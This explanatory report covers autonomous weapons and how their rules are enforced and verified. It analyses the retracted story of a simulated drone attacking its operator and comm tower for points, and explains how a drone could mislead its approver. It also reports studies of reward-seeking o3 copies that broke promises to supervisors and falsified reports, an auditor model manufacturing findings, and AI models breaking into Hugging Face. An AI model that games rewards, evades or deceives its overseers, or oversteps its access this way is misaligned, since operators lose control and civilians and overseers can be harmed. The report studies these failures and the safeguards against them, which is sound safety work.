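# Autonomous weapons and the rules they are given: enforcement, verification and accountability

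## What an autonomous weapon is and how it is given a rule

An autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Navies have for decades used guns that track and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, because a sailor would react too slowly. Newer weapons often rely on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself on examples or in simulation until it performs well, rather than engineers writing out its behaviour line by line. Armed forces set limits on all these weapons, such as staying inside an area, not firing on friendly troops or striking only what an officer has approved. Engineers and lawyers still disagree about whether such limits hold in battle, how anyone could show beforehand that they will, and who is accountable when they fail.

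### Autonomous weapons, piloted drones and decision support

The most widely used definition comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons in the American forces. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". To engage a target is to use force against it. A weapon that a person supervises and can stop still counts as autonomous, because it can fire without any action by that person. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank potential targets by itself, and steer itself to the selected target at the end of its approach.

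Many writers instead distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an attack, from one "on the loop", who can only interrupt it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with the supervised autonomous one. Writers use these terms loosely, though. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), classifies on-the-loop systems as "semi-autonomous", which contradicts the directive.

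Governments have worked on their own definition in Geneva, under a treaty that restricts particular conventional weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), covers systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a human sets the target's parameters beforehand. The group's final report of September 2026 replaces "can" with "capable of" and adds the condition that the attack results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this condition excludes very little, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. They find the American definition too broad as well, because it covers missile interceptors and even landmines, although the directive exempts mines from its requirements.

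The American and Geneva definitions differ on weapons that could act alone but whose owners don't let them. Just Security uses the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security therefore treats it as semi-autonomous in practice, because whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. In Geneva, shortly before the experts adopted their report, their chair said on the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose of its design, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that reading, the Altius is an autonomous weapon with a rule that an operator must approve each attack. That reading is more useful here because it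 leaves open whether the rule will hold.

Both definitions distinguish a group of targets that a person has selected, such as "that column of tanks", from a class of targets from which the weapon selects, such as "any tank of this model in the valley". This distinction can blur in battle. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against one tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes before the launch. The formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

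A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a person at a distance flies it and decides when it fires. An empty cockpit is therefore not evidence of autonomy. However, the same aircraft may have both remotely piloted and autonomous modes and switch easily between them.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a human decides whether to strike. It may have no weapon attached. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Defining Autonomy*, argues that the distinction between such software and a weapon system is out of date, and that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. The argument is strongest where the human approves whatever appears on the screen, because the software has then in effect selected the target. The distinction still matters where an officer checks each proposal against other information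 and often rejects it.

### How a rule gets into the machine

Suppose an army has a drone that attacks vehicles, and wants it to spare the army's own. The army can give the drone that rule in several ways, which differ in what enforces the rule at the moment of attack.

The oldest way to give an autonomous weapon a rule is to write it in code. For example, a programmer adds a line that forbids a drone to fire at any vehicle its recognition software labels "own". The computer enforces the rule by executing that line every time, but the label comes from cameras and software that can be wrong. The code therefore guarantees only that the drone will not fire at vehicles labelled "own". If the software mislabels one of the army's vehicles, the drone could still fire at it, which the army wanted the rule to prevent.

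Engineers can also give a weapon a rule through reward and penalty, using reinforcement learning. A program (the agent) receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Over many simulated missions, an algorithm alters the program so that actions which led to more total reward become more likely. The result is a policy, which is a mapping from observations to actions. To teach a drone to spare friendly vehicles, engineers reduce the reward whenever it hits one.

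Suppose an agent loses 50 points under such a penalty for hitting a friendly vehicle, earns 10 for destroying an enemy one, and earns nothing for holding fire. If the chance that a given vehicle is friendly is p, firing earns on average 10(1 − p) − 50p, or 10 − 60p, which is above zero whenever p is less than one in six. Training will therefore lead an agent that has learned its task perfectly to fire at a vehicle with a 15 per cent chance of being friendly. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers the threshold to about one in a hundred. No finite penalty brings it to zero, and a very large one produces a drone that hardly ever fires. Armies do not want that either. The Department of Defense states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

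Engineers also usually award and subtract points only during training, then freeze the policy before the drone goes into service. In battle, only the behavior learned in training enforces the rule.

Because learned behavior is hard to inspect, engineers often put something simpler between the learned controller and the weapon. A runtime monitor is a separate program that overrides the controller when it is about to break a limit. It might block any shot aimed inside a zone where the army knows it has troops. A physical interlock enforces a limit in hardware, for instance by keeping the firing circuit disconnected until the drone has crossed a set line. The learned controller cannot alter either safeguard, which is a considerable advantage, but both still need correct information. If an enemy feeds the drone a false satellite position, the monitor will protect the wrong piece of ground.

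The newest method is to give the weapon instructions in words, using a language model. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue it, and then trained further to follow requests. If the model controls or directs a drone, an operator could type "do not attack our own vehicles" and the sentence would become part of the model's input. The model may apply this instruction sensibly to cases that no programmer listed, such as a captured enemy truck driven by friendly soldiers. However, enforcement is weak because it relies only on the model's trained tendency to comply, and other text in the same input, including text that an enemy has planted, can work against the instruction.

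Finally, the army can make a person part of the mechanism. If the drone needs approval before each attack, a lock in code or hardware holds the weapon until the approval arrives, and the rule about friendly vehicles then depends on what the operator can see and how carefully he or she looks. If the operator can only stop an attack, the drone fires unless it is told not to. Stopping it requires a working radio link, an alert operator and enough time. There is often too little time in missile defence. *Warfare* cites the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome interceptors as systems that may allow human control but react far faster than any supervisor could.

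Real weapons combine these methods, so if one fails, another may catch the error. But the methods can share a weakness. For example, the code, the monitor and the operator may all depend on the same camera image.

### Where intent and behaviour part

The way from what a commander wants to what the drone does has three stretches, and things can go wrong on each.

Someone has to turn operator intent into a written rule. Operator intent is everything the operator and commander want the weapon to do and not to do, including what they never wrote down. Suppose the programmer writes, "Do not fire at a vehicle that answers with our coded radio signal." This rule doesn't protect an army truck whose radio has broken, so a drone that follows it exactly will destroy the truck. The rule also leaves out an allied column with different equipment and a captured tank that a friendly crew is driving home.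 Nobody mentioned these vehicles because they all took it for granted that the weapon should spare them.

The written rule then has to be turned into behaviour. If the drone learns its behaviour through training, this step can fail even if the rule is perfect. For example, engineers might train the recognition software on photographs of friendly vehicles, most of them taken on the pale gravel of one training ground. The software may come to rely on the gravel to identify the vehicles. Its scores will still be excellent, because the two appear together in those photographs, so the scores will not reveal the mistake. The penalty of 50 points is another example, because the army wrote "never" and the drone learned "not if the risk is above one in six".

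Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which soldiers use it. For example, snow may cover a vehicle's markings, smoke may hide half its hull, or its crew may hang branches over it. Any learning system may do worse in such conditions, but a weapon also has an opponent who creates them on purpose, by jamming the radio signal or painting his own tanks with the markings of the army using the weapon. The Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure, along with coding errors and human error.

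Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification, for example that the drone holds fire when the radio signal is present. Validation means showing that the specification captures what was wanted, which includes checking whether "answers with our radio signal" is a good stand-in for "ours". A drone can pass verification and still not do what was wanted, because the specification itself may be wrong.

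Tests can support both checks, but their results are weaker evidence than they appear. If a drone meets friendly vehicles in 1,000 independent trials and spares every one, the usual 95 per cent confidence bound still allows a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent. That bound holds only if the trials resemble the fighting to come. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, which is why the directive calls for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and for new tests when the environment changes.

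A weapon that kept learning in the field would be even harder to check, because the drone in use would differ from the one that was tested. Lundgren and Wood think such systems almost certainly could not go through the testing that armed forces need before they may lawfully use a weapon. In its draft, the GGE on LAWS similarly asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, "including through real-time machine learning".

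### What the law asks, and whom it protects

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on those who attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to check the target, choose means and a moment that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. These judgements can quickly become outdated. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. The duties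 fall on states and people, "not on machines", as the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) put it, and a rule inside the drone is at most a means by which people meet them.

"Do not harm your operator" and "spare our own vehicles" are different in kind from the three duties. Those duties chiefly protect civilians, and related rules protect fighters who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. An operator at a control station is usually a serving member of the force that owns the weapon, and the law of targeting was not written to protect a force from its own weapons. The operator is protected mainly by safety engineering. The Department of Defense requires operators to follow the law of war, their rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when and against whom to use force) and, as a separate item, "weapon system safety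 rules", which deal with mishaps such as unintended death or injury. Its term "unintended engagement" applies to both civilians and operators, since it means force against any person or object that commanders or operators did not intend to target, such as a family in a car or the soldier who launched the drone.

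## The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

The best-known example of a weapon breaking a rule that protects its operator is a story told in London in May 2023 by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. The events never happened, either in the air or in a simulator. The story is still worth analysing because its scoring is simple enough to put numbers on, and because researchers have since found related behaviour in real AI models.

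### What Hamilton said and what he corrected

Hamilton was speaking at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit on air and space combat. *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, an article on the defence news site The War Zone, reproduces the account from the society's report. Hamilton said the Air Force was training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final yes or no to each strike. The drone got points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to fire on a site it had correctly identified. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. In his account, the trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator, and it began to destroy the communication tower that carried the operator's orders instead.

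A screenshot of the society's report spread on social media. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, found one tweet about it with hundreds of shares and several versions on Facebook. News outlets also reported the test as real, including Task & Purpose in *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* and Defence Connect in *Skynet goes rogue*, a reference to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Their mistake was understandable, since Hamilton had said "we were training it in simulation".

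On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that such a simulation had taken place, but she gave Full Fact a different explanation, that the remarks seemed to have been "taken out of context". Full Fact could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners might have run, and did not learn who outside the military had come up with the thought experiment. The War Zone noted that the headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton also led a test group. However, Hamilton is the only known source for the story and has withdrawn his account, and there is no other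 evidence that the simulation happened.

Hamilton stood by the conclusion. He told the society that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to in order to see that this was "a plausible outcome". In the story, the drone earns points only by destroying sites, and the operator's refusals lower its score. Any behavior that stops the refusals therefore raises the score, and training makes that behavior more likely.

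### Ten missile sites and a penalty

Suppose there are ten missile sites, worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes strikes on four of them. A drone that obeys destroys six sites and earns 60 points. A drone that first kills the operator receives no vetoes, destroys all ten and earns 100. Training on points alone will therefore favour killing the operator, if the drone ever tries it.

Killing the operator would help the drone only if it could fire without receiving an instruction. In Hamilton's version, a human gave the final go-ahead, which a dead operator can't do. The story therefore requires a drone that strikes unless someone forbids it, or one that can ignore the approval step. The War Zone noticed the same problem and asked whether the drone could somehow rewrite its own parameters.

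If the engineers subtract 200 points for killing the operator, that act scores 100 − 200 = −100, much worse than obeying. But destroying the radio tower stops the vetoes just as well, carries no penalty and still earns 100. If the engineers penalize that too, the drone could earn 100 by flying behind a ridge where the radio doesn't reach, or by firing before the operator has had time to answer. Each penalty deters one method, and only if somebody thought of it beforehand. The operator wanted the drone to respect the vetoes, but nothing in the scoring rewards that.

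The penalty does not even rule out the act it was meant to prevent. Suppose a manoeuvre, such as firing at an antenna near the operator's vehicle, would let the drone attack the four vetoed sites but has a probability q of killing the operator. The manoeuvre earns 100 − 200q points on average, compared with 60 for obeying, so it scores higher whenever q is below 20 per cent. At 15 per cent, for example, it earns 70 points. In general, if disobeying gains G extra points and the penalty is P, disobeying scores higher on average whenever q is below G/P.

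A penalty of 2,000 lowers the threshold to 2 per cent, and 20,000 lowers it to 0.2 per cent. As with the penalty for hitting friendly vehicles, only an infinite one would lower it to zero. But every real flight has some chance of killing the operator, since a drone can always crash into its own control station. With an infinite penalty, every flight would therefore have an expected score of minus infinity, and the drone would do best to stay on the ground.

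Very large finite penalties also cause problems. Suppose even an obedient mission has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing the operator by accident. With a penalty of 60,000, that mission scores 60 − 60 = 0 on average, no better than staying on the ground. A disobedient mission with a total risk of 0.15 per cent scores 100 − 90 = 10. In this example, as the penalty rises, the average score for obeying reaches zero before the score for disobeying does.

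### Other ways to write the rule

Engineers have several alternatives to a bigger penalty. The table applies each one separately to the same ten sites, without the 200-point penalty. It assumes that the drone kills the operator or destroys the tower before the first decision arrives, and that the drone is free to fire if it receives no decision.

| Rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower |
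|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for every site destroyed | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Points only for approved strikes | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap on the rate of operator deaths | 60 | exceeds the cap | 100 |
| Lock on shots at the operator and tower | 60 | unavailable | unavailable |
| 10 points in compensation for each veto | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The most direct fix is to give points only for approved strikes. Without an operator there are no approvals, so killing the operator earns nothing. However, the drone can now earn 40 more points if the operator approves the other four sites. If the drone influences what the operator sees, training will favour whatever leads to approval. The drone might learn to send a picture from an angle that leaves out a clinic next to a launcher, or to report more confidence than its sensors justify. The operator would still be alive and in radio contact, but would be approving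 strikes based on bad information.

A cap on harm is the idea behind constrained reinforcement learning. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected harm stays below a limit:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the total reward, C is 1 if the operator dies and 0 otherwise, and d is the limit, say 0.1 per cent of missions. This limit rules out a policy that always uses the manoeuvre with a 15 per cent risk, no matter how many sites it frees. Many algorithms enforce the limit with a penalty that they adjust during training, raising it when the harm rate is above the limit and lowering it when the rate is below. Engineers therefore choose a harm rate they can defend instead of guessing how large the penalty should be.

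The cap covers only the harms that engineers count, so destroying the tower still earns 100 in the table. It also applies to an average over missions, so a manoeuvre with a 10 per cent chance of killing the operator meets a cap of 0.1 per cent if the drone uses it on one mission in a hundred. The algorithm measures the harm rate in the simulator, so the cap may not hold in battle.

The War Zone asked why the drone in the story merely lost points for attacking its own side, when engineers could have blocked such attacks entirely, for instance with a geofence, a boundary that software enforces around a place. A lock of this kind stops the drone from firing at the operator or the tower, however many points it would earn by doing so. Runtime monitors, like those on the Air Force's X-62A test aircraft, also work this way. But the drone can still fly behind the ridge and earn 100 points. A stronger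 lock disconnects the firing circuit until an approval for that particular site arrives. The drone then gains nothing by silencing the operator, whatever method it uses. This lock depends on the approval being genuine, and a misled operator will still open it, which is also a weakness of the approved-strikes rule. If engineers train the drone without the lock and add it afterwards, the drone may have learned to attack the tower, and then only the lock prevents it from doing so.

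In the last row of the table, the drone is indifferent to being stopped. Each time the operator vetoes a strike, the drone receives the 10 points it would have earned from it. Obeying then earns 60 + 40 = 100, exactly as much as killing the operator, so training doesn't favour the killing. Any small disadvantage to the killing, such as using up a missile, makes obedience the better choice. But the compensation has to be exact. At 8 points per veto, obeying earns only 92, so killing the operator again scores higher. At 12 points, obeying earns 108, and the drone does better by proposing targets that the operator is likely to refuse. An indifferent drone also has no incentive to protect the radio link, so it will take a shorter route even if that puts it out of contact.

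None of the four is enough by itself, but they work well together. A drone that scores points only for approved strikes, and whose firing circuit stays open until an approval arrives, has no reason to attack the operator or the tower. The remaining problem is how honestly it presents its targets, which is much harder to quantify.

### Would engineers build such a drone?

Full Fact cites a BBC report that a number of experts in defence and AI were "very sceptical" of Hamilton's original account. They had good reason to be, because a simulator for attacking missile sites has no obvious need to include the operator. The vetoes could come from a person at a desk or from a random number generator, and nothing the drone fired at in the simulation would affect them. For the story to happen, someone had to place an operator and a tower in the simulated world, let the drone target them, and program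 the vetoes to stop when either was destroyed. An engineer who did this would probably be testing for this failure. A competent engineer would also have given points only for approved strikes from the start.

The drone must also try the attack during training to learn that it earns more reward, because reinforcement learning strengthens only what the agent has tried. Early in training, the agent acts more or less at random, but training runs can be long enough to include even rare actions many times. If a random policy hits the operator in one mission out of 10,000, a run of a million missions contains about a hundred examples to learn from.

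So the critics are probably right about this drone. Their argument is weaker against the general worry, because engineers who know the problem well still write scoring rules that go wrong. Rosu and Wang (2026) describe a recent case in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, published on Anthropic's research blog. They were training a language model to investigate other models and report hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it according to how concerning its findings were, and then for identifying a behaviour they had planted. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

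This resembles the drone that learns to win approvals, because both scores depend on what somebody can be led to believe. Rosu and Wang found a better design by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by mixing in innocent models so that false alarms would be penalized. But they had to see the failures first, which in a research project takes only some time and computing. With a weapon, this is acceptable only if the failure shows up in simulation, and the critics are right that many simulators would leave out the objects needed to show it.

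### Evidence from trained AI models

Researchers have known for years that agents trained by reinforcement learning exploit badly chosen scores. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses this example to distinguish reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means taking actions that the designers did not intend but that earn high reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn high reward and acting on the answer. The boat agent was reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward.

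Hamilton's story mixes reward hacking with reward-seeking. As with the boat, the drone's behaviour becomes more common because it earns points. But Hamilton also said that the system "started realizing" the operator stood between it and its points, which describes reward-seeking. The difference matters for the critics' argument because a drone that only hacks its reward repeats what earned points in the simulator, so leaving the operator out of the simulator removes most of the danger. A reward-seeking drone could still work out for the first time in the field that silencing the operator would raise its score.

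The most detailed evidence on reward-seeking comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The study examined copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to serve its users and one that aims for high scores behave identically as long as the grader gives high scores to what users want.

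The researchers therefore made the two disagree. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If f is the style in question, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader likes f and users don't) − (rate of f when users like f and the grader doesn't)

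A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Typing the grader's preference into the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. Further comparisons put OpenAI's leadership in place of the users and used an invented European law as a control. During the run, the gaps in the grader's favour tended to grow, while the gaps between the other parties stayed comparatively flat, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

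One of their tests comes close to the operator's veto. A model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it cannot finish its coding task without the tool. The full paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the rates at which two of the saved copies broke the promise:

| Saved copy | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
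|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 9 per cent is as worrying as the 87 per cent, because the late copy looked very honest when it believed that honesty scored well. A tester who saw only that condition would have passed it. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

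Two tests give reason to trust the method. Højmark and colleagues first tried it on three models that they had deliberately trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of these each model was trained to please. They also applied it to an open model that another group had trained to cheat on tests. That model's average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified version.

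The results are also limited to unfinished copies of one model, mostly on programming tasks, and the claims cover only the kinds of task tested. The only replication so far, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It was a course project on a single model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

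Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why reward-seeking arises in some training runs and not in others. It sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains on a hundred kinds of mission. A trick that works in only one of them earns reward in about a hundredth of the training, but "work out what scores here and do that" can earn reward in all of it. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simplified mathematical model, similarly finds that enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it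 is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more variety this takes.

This prediction is awkward for weapons because varied training is the usual protection against distribution shift. Engineers who want a drone to cope with snow, smoke and jamming will train it in as many conditions as they can. That is probably safe in this respect for a small network that only steers and aims. Like the boat, such a network has no concept of a grader, so the main risk to check for is the older kind of reward hacking. The same safety can't be assumed for a language model that plans missions or directs other drones, because it has already learned concepts of operators, tests and scores from its training text. Meinke cites an incident in which AI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that act itself, and that the models had generalised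 to it from pursuing high scores.

Nobody has shown a weapon doing this. Weapons have killed people on their own side, but in the known cases, such as air-defence missiles fired at friendly aircraft, the cause was mistaken identity, not a search for points. The experiments do weaken one defence of the drone in Hamilton's story, that its makers would have noticed the problem in testing. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, it will also behave well in most tests. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking for reward-seeking during training as well as once a model is in use.

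## AI fighter pilots and training rules: the X-62A flights

The US Air Force has let AI agents fly a real fighter in mock combat. The aircraft, the X-62A, is an F-16 that engineers rebuilt as a flying simulator. The agents had to follow the training rules, which are the safety limits that pilots must observe in practice combat. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the agents never broke one. How far this result applies to a weapon in battle depends on what the rules covered and what enforced them.

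### Simulated wins without the rules

In August 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in one-against-one dogfights, meaning fights within visual range. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the agent from Lockheed Martin, which came second. An agent damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a narrow cone ahead of its own nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

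(3,000 − d) / 2,500

which is 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. The simulator rewarded only this damage, though the Lockheed team added rewards of its own to speed up learning. An agent therefore did best by getting very close to the other aircraft, which is dangerous in real flight. The simulator did have a floor at 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that sank below it lost.

The Lockheed agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. The winning agent also beat an Air Force pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that built the simulator. The agents had a large advantage because the simulator gave them the opponent's exact position and speed. They also flew without limits that real pilots must follow. Developers had not yet taught them to follow training rules, Defense News reported. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme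 for DARPA, said the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

The developers added these limits before the agents flew a real jet. They also moved on to simulations with missiles and several aircraft. TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* describes these simulations, in which the agents had to keep "clear avenues of fire", a restriction meant to stop them from hitting their own side.

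### Twenty-one flights

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, and DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports "some differences" between the flights and the simulation results. More flights followed in April 2023. In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test in real aircraft. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, then flew nose-to-nose passes. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the team changed over 100,000 lines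 of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

Sources disagree about whether those 21 flights include the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfight phase. But the Department of Defense's own update, cited in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023, as do Defense News and Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). The dogfights took place in September 2023, so the total almost certainly includes them.

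Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, but they never had to take over. DARPA reported no violations of the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, told reporters that trust in this programme meant "compliance with these well-codified norms" while achieving the aims of the dogfight. He added the agents sometimes behaved in ways the team had not expected.

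The results of the dogfights remain classified. Hefron argued that who won is beside the point, because the flights were meant to show that such agents can be tested safely. But without the results, outsiders can't tell how much following the rules reduced the agents' fighting ability. An agent can follow every rule by flying too cautiously, just as a drone with a huge penalty for hitting friendly forces may hardly ever fire. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a hint in December 2023, when he said of DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat that "the AI wins routinely", according to DefenseScoop. It is unclear whether he meant the flights or simulations.

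The 21 flights also provide less evidence of safety than their number suggests. Engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, and pilots switched between versions in the air, so the flights tested many different programs. Even 21 perfect flights by a single program would be too small a sample to show much about its safety.

It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the agents, because the published accounts of the dogfights do not separate what the agents had learned from what other safeguards enforced. The agents had learned some of the rules in simulation, where their developers rewarded them for correct behaviour. Johns Hopkins APL also implemented training rules and safety protocols in the software that connected the agents to the jet. The aircraft has its own protection as well, described in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured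 Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022). This protection confines an experiment to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, and turns off the experimental controller if a safety limit trips.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a protected boundary, and switches to a simple backup manoeuvre while escape is still possible. F-16s already carry one to avoid hitting the ground. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up, whatever the pilot is doing.

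The difficult part is knowing when escape is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who is exactly at the minimum safe distance from the lead aircraft but closing too fast to avoid breaking the distance rule. A monitor that measures only the current distance would react too late.

The speeds in the X-62A dogfights leave a safety pilot very little time to react. The 1,200 miles per hour is probably the closing speed, since two jets flying towards each other at 600 would produce it. At that speed, or 1,760 feet per second, they would close a gap of 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Kendall put the reaction time of the best pilots at a few tenths of a second. If a safety pilot took 0.3 seconds to begin moving the stick, the jets would close by about 530 feet in that time.

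Suppose a monitor must keep the jets at least 500 feet apart, they are heading straight at each other, and only one of them turns away. In a 5 g turn, it accelerates sideways at about 161 feet per second squared, so moving 500 feet to the side takes

√(2 × 500 / 161) ≈ 2.5 seconds

Rolling into the turn might take another second. In 3.5 seconds the gap shrinks by about 6,200 feet, so the monitor must act at that distance or earlier. But the X-62A could safely pass at 2,000 feet if the two jets were on paths that didn't meet. The monitor therefore has to predict the jets' paths, because distance alone doesn't determine whether they will collide.

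Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a monitor of this kind on the X-62A in September 2024. They describe each limit by a number h that is positive while the aircraft keeps the limit, such as its height above a floor. The monitor repeatedly calculates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, began now. It takes the lowest value of h along that imagined path, and also checks that the aircraft could complete the turn. Call the result H. As long as H is positive, the aircraft can still escape. The monitor then mixes two commands:

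command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βH)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to take over. If H is in seconds and β is 1, for example, the backup has 5 per cent of the control three seconds from the boundary, 37 per cent at one second, and all of it at the boundary.

How early the monitor must act also depends on the other limits. In a level turn, the radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravity and φ is the angle of bank, and the load on the aircraft is 1/cos φ. A jet flying at 800 feet per second and banking at 75 degrees turns with a radius of about 5,300 feet and a load of 3.9 g. A stricter load limit of 2 g would restrict the bank to 60 degrees and increase the radius to about 11,500 feet. A monitor guarding the edge of an airspace would then have to intervene more than twice as far from the edge.

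The tests covered limits on load, altitude and position, separately and together, in 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed inside its airspace and between its floor and ceiling, but it exceeded the 4 g load limit by fractions of a g because the monitor used a simplified model of how quickly the jet responds to commands. The mathematical guarantee holds only for that model. Engineers could fix the overshoot by setting the limit slightly lower. Mixing the commands also made the aircraft bob up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

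These flights did not test the monitor with an AI in control, and Singletary and colleagues leave avoiding nearby aircraft to future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers both, but only in simulation, where a monitor steered an X-62 flown by a neural network away from another aircraft. The flight test that Hobbs and colleagues planned relied on a lead aircraft flying a predictable, pre-planned manoeuvre. A dogfight would be harder still, because an opponent turns without warning, so the monitor would have to allow for the worst possible turn and intervene even earlier.

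### Why the method does not extend to "do not hit a friend"

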